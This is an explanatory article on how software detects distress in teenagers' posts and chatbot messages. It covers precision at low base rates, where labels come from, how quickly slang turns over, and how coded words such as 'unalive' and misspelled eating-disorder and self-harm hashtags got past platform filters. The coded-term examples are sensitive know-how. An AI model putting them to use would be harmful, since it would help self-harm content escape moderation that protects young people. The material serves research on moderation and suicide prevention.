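# Recognising distress in young people's changing slang, irony and memes

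## What distress detectors do and how their errors are counted

Distress detection uses software to find signs of psychological suffering in what people write or post. Social media platforms use it to scan posts, some schools use it to monitor pupils' laptops and accounts, and crisis lines use it to decide whose message a counsellor should open first. Chatbots such as ChatGPT now have to do something similar during conversations. All of these systems have difficulty with teenagers because their vocabulary changes quickly, they sometimes respell words to avoid filters, and the same sentence can be a joke from one teenager and a disclosure from another.

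Distress here means any state, from low mood to suicidal crisis, in which a person may need help. A detector is any system that marks text or images as possible signs of distress. An assistant is a chatbot built on a large language model, and it must both notice distress and respond to it.

A good deal of young people's distress now reaches AI assistants. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 63.3% had told nobody about it. A similar survey a year earlier found 13.1%, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). But the question asked broadly about advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which would include the 15-year-old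 in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) who kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK after a chemistry test.

Other surveys' figures differ widely from that one and from each other. The Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* reports one in four of nearly 11,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales, while Sandle's *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (2026) reports nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England. Much of that gap is probably due to differences in what the surveys counted as support.

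### What a message can show

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life. It is passive when a person wishes to be dead and active when the person thinks of ending their life. Researchers differ on what counts as active. The review *Suicidality and Non-Suicidal Self-Injury* uses the term only for thoughts that come with a plan and an intent to act. *Developmental predictors of suicide attempts from childhood to early adulthood* describes a broader definition from the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical interview. On that scale, active ideation can come with or without intent, and a plan is a further step. Two datasets can therefore use the label "active" for different kinds of thoughts.

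*Psychological, social, and neurobiological correlates of non-suicidal self-injury and suicidal behavior* defines self-harm without suicidal intent as deliberate damage to one's own body with no wish to die. A suicide attempt requires at least some intent to die. The injury may look the same in both cases, and people may report it in the same words.

Short-term suicide risk is different because it is a forecast of how likely someone is to attempt suicide in the coming hours or days.

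Text can show that a person has stated suicidal thoughts, mentioned self-harm or asked for help. It shows intent only if the writer states it, and people often don't. Even clinical records, which usually hold far more information than a single chat message, can leave intent unclear. *Assessing Detection of Children With Suicide-Related Emergencies* sorted children's emergency visits using the full notes of physicians, nurses and social workers, and still needed one category for self-injury with unknown intent and another for "not enough information".

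The evidence for detecting short-term risk from text is even more limited. *In Their Own Words* examined the phone typing of five adolescents who entered hospital in a suicidal crisis during a six-month study, about 21,000 entries each. According to the paper, nobody yet knew how well language sensing performs in such periods, and five cases are too few to settle that. A flag is best read as a claim that somebody should look at the message.

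### From message to flag to action

The simplest detector is a lexicon, a list of words and phrases that trigger a flag. Anyone can read the list to see why a message was flagged. But if "killing me" is on the list, the detector will flag "this homework is killing me", and it will miss a new euphemism until somebody adds it.

A fine-tuned classifier starts from a language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018 after training it on a large body of general text. Developers train the model further on messages that people have labelled as relevant or irrelevant. It then gives each new message a score, and the operator chooses the score above which a message is flagged. Because the score depends on the whole message, "killing me" can raise it less when the message also contains "homework". How the classifier interprets slang depends on its training text, which becomes outdated as slang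 changes.

To use a prompted language model, the operator writes instructions in ordinary language and supplies few or no labelled examples. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) prompts the model to act as a psychological analyst and judge separately whether the text shows suicidal intent, whether it mentions a plan, method or timing, and whether the language is metaphorical or exaggerated. In the paper's sample output, the model labels a complaint about homework as hyperbole. This is closer to how a person would read the message, but it does not guarantee better results. *Identifying Suicide-Related Language in Smartphone Keyboard Entries Among High-Risk Adolescents* found that a lexicon built from adolescents' own language outperformed prompted models on phone text.

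What happens after a detector flags a message depends on the setting. On a platform or a school device, the young person is usually writing to somebody else or typing a search. The flag may go to a human reviewer, who can dismiss it, send the writer a helpline number, contact a school counsellor or parent, or, in the most serious cases, call emergency services. Everyone who writes to a crisis line has come for help, so the detector there sorts the queue by urgency. Its typical error is to place someone in danger behind someone who could have waited.

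An assistant receives the message itself and has to answer within seconds. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It later added "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about warning signs in earlier chats, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). ChatGPT can draw on these notes for a limited time, so that an ordinary-looking request gets a more careful answer if it follows an alarming conversation.

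ChatGPT can also alert a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's, but these alerts have proved unreliable in testing. For *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, testers opened more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents. They explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for a few minutes to an hour, and no alert arrived. Accounts tested this way for weeks produced four alerts in total, one of them three days after the first crisis-level disclosure.

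Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend more on an account's accumulated history than on the severity of a message. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive, which would explain some of the accounts that produced no alerts, but not those linked for longer. None of this involved slang or irony. An outsider also cannot tell whether the detector missed the messages or caught them and a later rule blocked the alert.

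### Counting the errors

Evaluators describe a detector's errors with a handful of ratios:

- Recall is the share of truly relevant messages that the detector catches. Medical papers call it sensitivity.
- Specificity is the share of irrelevant messages that it correctly leaves alone.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are truly relevant.
- The base rate is the share of all messages that are relevant before any detector runs.
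- F1 combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low whenever either of them is low.

Suppose a school system scans 100,000 messages, of which 400 (0.4%) are relevant. A detector with 86% recall and 99.7% specificity catches 344 of the 400 and misses 56. It also wrongly flags 0.3% of the 99,600 irrelevant messages, or about 299. The reviewer therefore opens about 643 flagged messages, of which 344 are relevant, so precision is about 53%.

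Now let the base rate fall to 0.06% and leave the detector alone. There are 60 relevant messages and it catches about 52, but the pool of irrelevant messages has hardly changed, so there are still about 300 false alarms. Precision drops to about 15%. The general rule is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

| Base rate | Relevant messages | Caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
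|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 43,000 | 150 | 99.7% | 0.92 |
| 0.4% | 400 | 344 | 299 | 53% | 0.66 |
| 0.06% | 60 | 52 | 300 | 15% | 0.25 |

The top row represents the many research datasets that have about as many distressed posts as ordinary ones. A detector can score an F1 of 0.92 on such a dataset and still overwhelm a school counsellor with false alarms. Accuracy, the share of all messages sorted correctly, is misleading at these low base rates, because a program that never flags anything would be 99.6% accurate, the same as the detector in the middle row.

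The bottom row is close to what a general-purpose assistant faces. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, and that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible planning or intent. These figures cover users of all ages and come from the company's own detection, so its errors affect them. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

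Lowering a detector's threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the only consequence is a gentler reply with a helpline number, a precision of 15% may be acceptable. False alarms matter more when a flag sends a message to a parent, and even a correct alert can harm a teenager whose father is violent.

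Low base rates reduce precision most severely in forecasting. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies that tried to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%. At the rates of suicide and self-harm in the study populations, precision was only 6% to 17%, and the reviewers judged the algorithms too inaccurate for screening.

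Some individual studies look far better, which the reviewers attribute to study design. Many compared known cases with a control group of similar size, which sets the base rate near 50%. In one study of 600 children in emergency departments, 47.3% were cases and precision was 90.3%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision would fall to about 14% in a population where 1.5% self-harm in a year, the figure Spittal and colleagues use for the general population. These numbers don't measure how well a detector recognises a message about suicide, which is an easier task than predicting an attempt.

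### Where the labels come from

Every ratio above depends on someone's decision about which messages were "truly relevant". Usually, outside annotators decide by reading each message and applying a written guide. They may be students, paid workers or clinicians, and they seldom know the writer or the writer's slang. Expertise helps, but experts still disagree. OpenAI reports that clinicians judging whether ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations were desirable agreed 71% to 77% of the time, even though they could read the conversation.

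A cheaper method labels people instead of messages. Researchers collect accounts that post "I have depression" or belong to a depression forum, and treat everything those accounts write as the language of depressed people. Shani and Stade (2025), in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, object that such proxies have poor validity. They rank a structured interview by a clinician first and a well-tested questionnaire second, though a depression questionnaire may also pick up general distress or anxiety. Interviews are expensive, so large datasets rarely include them. Shani and Stade also note that people cross diagnostic thresholds from week to week, so a yes-or-no label can soon be out of date.

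The young people themselves can supply two kinds of label: what a phrase means among their friends, and how they felt when they wrote it. Studies that collect the second kind show how much a writer's feelings can differ from what the text suggests.

Brown, Bendig and colleagues (2019), in *Can acute suicidality be predicted by Instagram data?*, interviewed 52 young German-speaking Instagram users, on average 16 years old, who had posted pictures of self-injury and had at some time thought of suicide. Twenty-five were having suicidal thoughts on the day of the interview. They used more negative emotion words than the rest in the interviews, but not in their captions from the previous four weeks. The sample is small and the method only counted words, so a better detector might have found something in the captions. An annotator working from word choice alone would still have had little evidence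 of which users were having suicidal thoughts.

For *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026), eighty adolescents from a study of depression and suicide risk donated about 2.4 million private Instagram messages. Ten language models received material from a 30-day window and predicted how each adolescent had answered eight questionnaires. With the better of two search methods, the predictions correlated modestly with the real answers on the three questionnaires about visible events: 0.38 for how often the adolescents communicated about mental health online, 0.31 for discrimination and 0.27 for bad treatment by peers. For the other five, which included social support, belonging and sleep, the correlations were near zero or negative.

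On social support, models found kind messages from friends and concluded that the adolescent felt supported, though the adolescent often reported otherwise. On social comparison, the models mostly guessed near the middle, so their predicted scores were close to the real ones (83% by the study's measure of closeness) even though they ranked the adolescents in slightly reversed order. All ten were open-weight models that could run inside the researchers' secure system. A stronger model might well find more in the same archive, but it could not detect feelings that the archive held no evidence of.

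A recall of 86% against annotators' labels means that the detector caught 86% of the messages that looked distressed to the annotators. If a teenager who is thinking of suicide posts only song lyrics and holiday photographs, those posts may not be among the 56 misses, because nobody labelled them as relevant.

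## How fast teenage vocabulary changes

Annotators and detectors rely on knowledge of what teenagers' words mean, and that knowledge goes out of date. Turnover is the rate at which a group replaces its words, drops them or gives them new meanings. Each of these changes causes different problems for a detector.

Sometimes the word itself is new. A lexicon written in 2021 could not have included "rizz", meaning charisma, which an online content creator popularised in 2022 and Oxford University Press chose as its word of the year in 2023.

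Sometimes an old word takes on a new sense. In *Diffusion of Lexical Change in Social Media*, Eisenstein, O'Connor and colleagues (2012) checked 300 uses of "ion" on American Twitter. In 294, it clearly meant "I don't", as in "ion even care", and only two were about chemistry. A detector trained only on the older sense will get those sentences wrong, and the spelling will not look unusual.

A word can also keep its form and meaning while people use it more or less often. *Slangvolution* (Keidar, Opedal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "duckface", a word for a pouting expression in photographs, which became much rarer on Twitter between 2010 and 2020 but kept much the same meaning. A detector would still interpret the word correctly, but if a word on its list becomes more or less common, it will produce more or fewer flags than when the developers tested the list.

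### Why adolescents are ahead

The usual explanation of why adolescents lead language change comes from the linguist William Labov. Small children learn to speak much like the people who raise them. As they spend more time with older children, they pick up changes already under way in the community and take them a little further, a process Labov calls incrementation. It slows around the end of the teens, when a person's speech largely settles, and the next cohort takes the same changes further.

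People in their late teens should therefore use the newest forms most, because younger children have not caught up yet and adults stopped at an earlier stage of the change. Sali Tagliamonte and Alexandra D'Arcy looked for this adolescent peak among speakers in Toronto and found it for several changes in progress, including "be like" for reporting speech ("she was like, no way").

Labov developed the theory of incrementation for sound changes that take generations, and Tagliamonte and D'Arcy extended it to grammar and conversation. Slang changes faster and people choose it more deliberately, so incrementation probably explains only part of how it changes. Slang also shows who belongs to a group, and a word is less useful for that once parents and teachers have learned it.

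Teenagers may speak differently from adults because of age-grading or because the language is changing. In age-grading, people use a form while they are young and give it up as they get older, and the next cohort does the same. In lasting change, a cohort keeps the form into adulthood. Both make a form common among the young and rare among the old, so researchers cannot tell them apart from a single survey and have to survey again years later. Age-graded expressions are easier to handle for a detector aimed at 15-year-olds, because the next set of 15-year-olds will use them too.

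Dalzell, in *words that shouldn't be?*, a series of essays from the American broadcaster PBS, observes that most people stop acquiring new slang as they pass from their teens into their twenties and keep a core vocabulary from their youth. If that is right, the slang a 35-year-old moderator knows is roughly fifteen years old, unless they have made a special effort to keep up.

### How long slang lasts

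Connie Eble, a linguist at the University of North Carolina, has asked her students since the early 1970s to write down the slang they hear around campus. In *Slang and Sociability* (1996), she put the collection at more than 10,000 examples after twenty years. According to the online magazine Slate, she found that more than half of the items had been submitted only once. Many words survived from one year to the next, but only a tiny minority lasted a decade.

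This is the best-known evidence that student slang is short-lived, but it probably overstates how quickly words disappear. The lists record what students thought worth writing down. A word that only one student submitted may have been in use for years, and students may stop submitting a word because it has become too ordinary to count as slang. Her students were also a few years older than most of the teenagers that schools and platforms worry about.

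The most popular slang terms seem to last much longer. The chapter reprinted in PBS's *words that shouldn't be?* lists the forty terms that at least thirty students submitted between 1972 and 1993, including "awesome", "dude", "clueless", "hot" and "pig out". Most English speakers would still understand these.

Julie Coleman, professor of English language at the University of Leicester, found similar durability in a slang glossary that the US Air Force compiled in 1973. It was written for 591 prisoners of war returning from Vietnam, so that they could talk to their teenage children. Many of the entries were not new. "Out of sight" dates from 1891 and "dude" from 1918. Most of the new terms were still in informal use almost forty years later.

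Eble's and Coleman's findings are compatible because they draw on different sets of words. Eble counted everything that students submitted, including one-off jokes such as "a dangling modifier" for a single earring. The Air Force presumably listed terms that were already common enough to puzzle a returning father. Most slang seems to die early, but the part that becomes widely known can last for decades. If a developer adds a term to a lexicon only after it is widely known, it may therefore stay useful for a long time, but the developer will have missed it while it was new.

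Slang also varies within a single place and year. In 1895 Willard Gore collected about 500 slang items from 200 students at the University of Michigan and showed the list to a class of 65. Many in the class did not know a large number of the words, even though students at their own university had supplied them.

### Counting change on Twitter and Reddit

Social media gave linguists enough dated text to track how often words were used from week to week. Eisenstein and colleagues used 107 million tweets from 2009 to 2012, by 2.7 million accounts in the 200 largest American metropolitan areas. Of the 100,000 most frequent terms, 4,854 (under 5%) changed significantly in frequency over about three years. Removing names, hashtags and foreign words left 2,603. The method somewhat underestimates change, since a word that was popular only briefly might never reach the top 100,000.

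The new words spread unevenly. Cities influenced each other more when they were close together or large, and above all when their racial make-up was similar. One abbreviation for laughter started around Cleveland and became common in Pennsylvania and the mid-Atlantic states but stayed rare in Detroit and Chicago. A list of current slang that is accurate for teenagers in one city can therefore be wrong for those in another.

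Grieve, Nini and Guo (2017), in *Analyzing lexical emergence in modern American English online*, searched a multi-billion-word collection of tweets from October 2013 to November 2014 for new word forms and identified 29. This number is surprisingly small, but it includes only the forms that their method picked out as emerging across a very large body of text. A word confined to one school or group chat would have had no chance of appearing.

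In *Making "fetch" happen*, Stewart and Eisenstein (2017) studied what separates the words that last from the rest. Using 1.6 billion Reddit comments from June 2013 to May 2016, they compared 1,120 nonstandard words that were growing with 530 that rose and then declined. For each word, they counted the different three-word sequences in which it appeared and subtracted the number expected from its frequency alone. A high score means that people use the word in many kinds of sentence.

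This variety predicted survival better than the number of users, threads or communities that had adopted the word. After adjustment for frequency and those social measures, words in the lowest tenth for variety had a less than 40% chance of growing, compared with nearly 70% for words in the highest tenth. The samples had equal numbers of growing and declining words, so guessing would give 50%. "Kinda" scored high for variety in its early months and grew, while "sorta", which means the same, scored low and declined.

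Stewart and Eisenstein treat the growing and declining words as broadly similar in how they were formed, but respellings made up 7.4% of the growing words and 20.4% of the declining ones. If that pattern holds elsewhere, spellings altered to get past filters may be among the quickest words to fall out of use.

Sun, Jiang and Xu reach a different conclusion about the causes in *The Emergence and Propagation of Online Slang*. In ten years of data from 1,000 Reddit communities, they found that social factors predicted the emergence and spread of slang better than linguistic ones did. The results may conflict partly because Sun and colleagues also studied how slang first emerges. Until researchers resolve the conflict, developers have no very reliable way to tell which of this month's new words will still matter next year.

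### Frequency changes more than meaning

Keidar and colleagues compared 100 slang words with 100 standard ones, using tweets from 2010 and 2020. They measured the change in a word's frequency as:

frequency shift = log(frequency in 2020 ÷ frequency in 2010)

They corrected for the growth of Twitter and found an average shift in log frequency of −0.486 for slang and +0.533 for standard words. If the logarithm is natural, the typical slang word fell to about 62% of its earlier frequency, and the typical standard word rose to about 170%. Slang also varied more. A slang word one standard deviation from the slang average differed from it by a factor of about five, compared with about three for standard words. The largest rises and the largest falls were both in slang.

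To measure change in meaning, the researchers used a language model to turn each use of a word into a list of numbers that reflects the surrounding sentence, then calculated how far the 2010 uses lay from the 2020 uses. On a scale from 0 to 1, slang averaged 0.564 and standard words 0.648, so slang had changed less in meaning. The measure is fairly rough. On a standard test with 37 English words, its ranking of how much each word's meaning had changed correlated only 0.49 with the reference ranking.

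The result is encouraging for anyone maintaining a detector, because it suggests that slang words tend to keep their meaning. But the study's main comparison excluded every word with both a slang and a standard meaning, such as "tool". These words cause the most trouble in distress detection, because a teenager who writes "I'm dead" may mean that something was funny. The study also took its slang words from an online dictionary as it stood in June 2021, which favours terms that somebody had thought worth recording. It compared two snapshots ten years apart, so it would miss a word that appeared in 2013 and vanished by 2016.

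None of these counts covers TikTok. Short videos may well have made slang change faster, as many people assume, but data from Twitter and Reddit can't confirm it. Ryskina, Gormley and colleagues (2026) study what accompanies the creation of new words on social media and in published writing, not how long the words last.

The slang term "six-seven" began in a rap song and became associated with a basketball player's height. By 2025, American schoolchildren were saying it whenever the two numbers came up. It has no fixed meaning, so defining it in a lexicon would achieve very little.

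### How much of a message is slang

Slang may also make up only a small part of what teenagers write. In 2008 Tagliamonte and Derek Denis published a study of more than a million words of instant messages by 72 Toronto teenagers. Distinctive forms such as "lol" and other abbreviations made up less than 3% of the words, and the grammar largely followed the same patterns as the teenagers' speech.

That is good evidence that teenagers don't write in a separate language that adults and software would have to learn from scratch, but weaker evidence that slang can be ignored. If 3% of words were distinctive and scattered evenly, about a quarter of ten-word messages would contain at least one (1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26). One word can also change how the rest of the sentence should be read. The study is also old and covers typed conversations between friends rather than captions, comments or memes.

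### Whether words for distress change as fast

A distress detector only needs to track the slang that young people use when they are suffering, and there are reasons to think that this slang changes more slowly than the rest.

Eble sorted her forty most frequent slang terms by meaning and found that they mostly concern approval, rejection and having fun, such as words for "excellent", "drunk", "attractive" or "socially inept person". The nearest thing to distress is "the pits", for the worst possible situation. She argues that slang covers a narrow range of experience because its purpose is sociability. If so, teenagers may have less reason to keep inventing words for despair than for having fun.

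Some informal words about feelings have also lasted well. Coleman's list of survivors from 1973 includes "bummer", "uptight" and "burned out", although "bummer" has broadened and no longer necessarily refers to drugs. These are only a few examples, and they weren't chosen to test how long such words last.

The largest body of relevant text is the 575,261 posts that Lind, Razi and colleagues (2025) analysed in *When "Self-Harm" Means "Suicide"*. Users aged 13 to 24 had filed these posts under "Self Harm" on an online peer support platform. The most common words were mostly plain English that a teenager could have written in 1990: "feel" appeared 96,323 times, "life" 55,088, "die" 42,549, "anymore" 41,854 and "kill" 29,159.

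Newer or shorter-lived words also appear around this core. The words typical of particular topics include "idk" (I don't know), "rn" (right now) and "kinda". Stewart and Eisenstein found that "idk" and "kinda" were growing on Reddit. Posts offering support often mentioned "kik", a messaging app that was popular with teenagers in the 2010s. "Clean" appeared 26,384 times and clustered with "relapse", "urge" and "weeks", so it usually seems to mean that the writer has gone some time without self-harm. The word is old, but this sense is borrowed from talk about addiction, and a lexicon of negative words would probably not include it.

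These counts are weaker evidence of stability than they look. Lind and colleagues pooled the posts instead of comparing one year with another. They counted single words, which splits up phrases such as "I want to die", and they removed punctuation, numbers and any word that appeared only once. The twenty most common words will nearly always be ordinary ones, even if the posts contain a lot of slang. The young people posting had also come to a mental health platform to be understood, so they had less reason to disguise their meaning than someone writing where a filter might catch it or a parent might read it.

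None of these studies measured how fast the vocabulary of distress changes compared with slang in general. To measure this, researchers would need messages written in several successive years by young people of the same age, and the writers would have to confirm which messages expressed distress. Researchers could then count how many expressions from one year survived into the next, and do the same for a matched set of slang. From word lists alone, they could not tell whether a phrase had fallen out of use or fewer people felt that way.

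The most reasonable guess for now is that direct statements such as "I want to die" change very little, because they use common words that people need for other purposes. Euphemisms, altered spellings and jokes probably change much faster. A detector could therefore keep catching the most explicit messages for years while missing more and more of the indirect ones, and a test made up mainly of explicit messages would not reveal the decline.

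### Clinical words in everyday talk

A word that stays in use can still become weaker evidence of distress. The psychologist Nick Haslam uses "concept creep" to describe how psychology's concepts of harm and disorder have expanded outwards to new kinds of experience and downwards to milder ones. "Trauma" is a standard example, as people now apply it to events far less extreme than those clinicians once had in mind. Similarly, a student may say they are "depressed" about a mark or "so OCD" about a tidy desk.

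Downward change, in which a word comes to cover milder feelings, matters most for a detector. If more people write "depressed" when they mean disappointed, the word will cause more false alarms. But the effect depends on what the detector is meant to find. A teenager who calls an ordinary bad week "depression" may not have the disorder but may still feel low and want to talk to someone. A detector of general distress should perhaps flag that message, even though a detector of clinical depression should not.

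Clinical language has become more common online. Stupinski, Alshaabi and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying language changes surrounding mental health on Twitter*, followed a 10% sample of English tweets and found that "mental health" rose nearly a hundredfold in rank among two-word phrases between 2012 and 2018. On the day of a large annual awareness campaign, the share of messages mentioning it rose from roughly 1 in 10,000 in 2012 to roughly 1 in 100 in 2018.

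Much of that was repetition. On the 2018 campaign day, tweets in the sample that mentioned mental health contained about 4.4 million words, but only about 260,000 excluding retweets. Use of the phrase "mental health" also surged after mass shootings, celebrity suicides and the release of a television drama about a teenager's suicide. A detector that counted such phrases would have raised many more flags on those days, many of them for people passing on the news or a campaign slogan.

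These figures measure how often people of all ages used the words, not what they meant by them. More personal phrases such as "my depression" also became more common, mostly in tweets that people wrote themselves. More people may have been willing to disclose a diagnosis, as Stupinski and colleagues suggest when they describe stigma as falling. It's also possible that more people were using "depression" for a bad mood. Telling these explanations apart would require reading the tweets or asking the writers.

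### When "self-harm" covers suicide

Young people may call an injury "self-harm" even when the person had some wish to die. British health service guidelines also apply the term to self-injury and self-poisoning whatever the intent.

Lind and colleagues used a topic model, a program that sorts words into groups by how often they occur together. Because most posts were very short, they first combined each user's posts into one document, which gave 112,626 documents. The model produced twelve topics, and two of the researchers named them from their most typical words. For 42.45% of users, the main topic concerned self-injury without explicit reference to death. For 39.44%, it was morbid or suicidal. The most common single topic was "hopeless suicide".

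The second figure is broader than it sounds because the researchers counted a topic as morbid or suicidal if such words appeared among its twenty most typical words. This brought in topics such as "explicit self-loathing" and "philosophical thoughts". "Hopeless suicide" alone was the main topic for 14,185 users, or 12.6%.

It is also doubtful that these users had given "self-harm" a new meaning. The platform made them choose one of 33 labels for every post, and none was "Suicide", so "Self Harm" was an obvious choice for someone thinking of suicide. Lind and colleagues offer this explanation, and note that earlier studies of text collected around the term had found topics more specifically about self-injury. The platform has since stopped requiring a label, so comparing posts from before and after that change could test the explanation.

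Whichever explanation is right, the category is a poor source of training labels. A developer who used these posts as examples of self-injury without suicidal intent would include posts from tens of thousands of users who wrote mainly about death, suicide or hating themselves. The resulting detector could learn to classify suicidal messages as less urgent.

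## Words altered to avoid filters and adults

A coded term is a spelling, euphemism or emoji that people use to hide a subject from filters or outsiders. Someone who types "depressi0n" with a zero expects friends to understand the word and hopes a filter won't detect it.

Ordinary slang also excludes outsiders, but teenagers would keep replacing it even if nobody monitored them. Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues (2024), in *Among the New Words*, attribute the difference to power. People use coded terms on social media, popularly called "algospeak", because a platform can delete their posts or shrink their audience. The detector therefore helps cause the change, because blocking a word gives teenagers a reason to replace it. Adding "rizz" to a lexicon has no effect on how long they use it.

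### From blocked word to ordinary word

The cycle starts when a platform restricts a word, or when people believe it has. TikTok publishes no list of restricted words, so users have to guess. In interviews in June and July 2022, 19 creators described working out the rules by trial and error and by watching what others avoided. After TikTok removed the sound from a video, one creator inferred that there was a secret word list. Another doubted that TikTok was checking for the word "abortion" and was surprised that people disguised it.

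Next, somebody tries a variant. The creators thought a new word worked better than a respelling, because TikTok could easily recognise numbers standing in for letters. If the variant seems to work, other people copy it. Eventually moderators, journalists and parents learn it too. The platform may then restrict the variant, which starts the cycle again, or the word may pass into everyday speech.

"Unalive" means to kill or to die by suicide. In Illinois Public Media's *From ‘cool’ to ‘selfie’ to ‘slay’*, the linguist Adam Aleksic traces the word to a 2013 Spider-Man meme and says it returned in a 2018 meme about the game Roblox. People discussing mental health on TikTok then adopted it because, he says, the platform suppressed videos containing "kill". He says TikTok now censors "unalive" too, and users have started replacing its letters with symbols.

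The word "unalive" has spread to places where no filter applies. Aleksic describes school essays about Hamlet "unaliving himself" and a Seattle museum that used the word in 2024 for the suicide of the musician Kurt Cobain. In CKPG Today's *Online, ‘unalive’ means death or suicide* (2023), a New Jersey teacher of English as a second language reports that her pupils know "unalive" but may never have heard the word "suicide". They complain "I feel so unalive" when they lose their phones.

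Hughes and colleagues say that some might now consider "unalive" general TikTok or Gen Z slang. They also observe that people censor themselves even on sites such as Tumblr, which they say does not monitor text. Other coded terms disappear soon after becoming popular, according to an interview published by the University of Illinois. This evidence is anecdotal, and neither source counts how often young people say "unalive" or how many still say "suicide".

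### What followed Instagram's hashtag bans

The best measurements of altered spellings come from an older case, Instagram's ban on several hashtags that promoted eating disorders, around April 2012. In *Thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) collected posts from January 2011 to November 2014 and identified 17 hashtags that Instagram had restricted in some way. They searched for similar spellings, checked them by hand and found 672 variants, or about 40 for each restricted tag. About 2.4 million posts carried a restricted tag or a variant, and 51% of those had only variants, so a filter for the 17 original tags would have missed about half of the posts.

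According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), posts that got past Instagram's word bans with variant tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the larger eating disorder community did.

In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) used the same posts to study how much the spellings had changed and who was changing them. They measured edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one spelling into another. "Anarexia" is one edit from "anorexia", and "anarexyia" is two. Variants became more common after the ban, and use of those three or four edits from the original spelling grew particularly quickly.

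To check whether the ban was responsible for the variants, the researchers compared Instagram with Twitter, which had not restricted the tags. Variants appeared in 51.9% of the Instagram posts but only 15.0% of 4,043 tweets. After the ban, the share of posts with variants rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram but did not change significantly on Twitter. Only 23 of the 608 tweets with variants contained one that was more than a single edit from the original tag.

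This is good evidence that the ban produced most of the variation, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers searched Twitter for tags from the Instagram list, so they would have missed any variant that existed only on Twitter. They also defined variants broadly. The most common one-edit variants included "bulimic" and "eatingdisorders", ordinary words that people may have used without thinking about the ban. One-edit variants appeared in 41.1% of the Instagram posts, so the true share of deliberate evasion could be well below 51.9%.

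Newcomers, defined as people less than ten weeks past their first such post, used the most heavily altered spellings. Over time they drifted back towards standard spellings, while newer arrivals pushed the alterations further. This is unusual, because newcomers to online communities often adopt the latest words and then keep them. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have wanted to prove that they belonged, or to claim a tag as their own. Alternatively, many "newcomers" may have been experienced users who opened new accounts after Instagram banned their old ones. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations because Instagram did not reveal when each person had joined.

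Self-harm tags changed in a similar way. For *Secret Society 123*, Moreno, Ton and colleagues (2016) searched Instagram for "#selfharmmm" because it blocked searches for "#selfharm". From 201 posts, they identified ten ambiguous tags that people used for self-injury, only about a third of which triggered a content warning. One was "#cat", which is harder to block than "#selfharmmm" because blocking it would also hide a huge number of cat pictures.

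Another tag, for mental illness more broadly, grew from about 900,000 search results to more than 1.5 million. *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs*, a review that includes Moreno's study, reports that this took 150 days, or roughly 4,000 new results a day. These figures count posts and don't measure how many young people were in distress.

Gerrard, in *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018), reports that some people posting pro-eating-disorder material had begun to avoid hashtags and other textual clues altogether. A better list of altered words would not help to find those posts.

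Neither Instagram study of eating disorder tags measured how much people would have posted without the ban, or how many teenagers never came across the material because of it, so the studies don't establish the Georgia Tech headline's suggestion that bans do more harm than good. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compares eating disorder discussions on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok, and links weaker moderation to echo chambers that amplify pro-anorexia rhetoric. A ban may well reduce how much harmful material young people see while making the rest harder to detect.

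### Self-injury posts on TikTok

On TikTok, a post's meaning may be split between its title, the text on screen, the sound and the images. Martínez-Pastor, Blanco-Ruiz and Feijóo (2025), in *Digital mental health and hidden support*, analysed 400 posts about self-injury that they collected between January and April 2024. They found 102 by searching for hashtags known from earlier research. The other 298 came from the feed of an account they set up to behave like a teenager with a growing interest in the subject.

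Of the video titles, 82.2% did not mention any mental illness or disorder, and 95.8% did not mention wounds. Users often referred to scars by metaphor. The text inside the videos was more open, and 59.2% of videos referred to self-harm in some way. A detector that read only titles would miss many references that it could find in the on-screen text.

The figures on video titles are weaker evidence of evasion than they seem, because self-injury is not a disorder and people rarely put a diagnosis in the title of any video. The captions are stronger evidence. Some users asked viewers to block them instead of reporting them, and one pleaded with TikTok in Spanish not to ban the account.

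None of the 400 posts carried a warning from TikTok, and 97.5% of the accounts were still active. Martínez-Pastor and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the content had got past moderation. However, they could only sample posts that were still online, so they can show that many self-injury posts survived, but not what share of the total that was.

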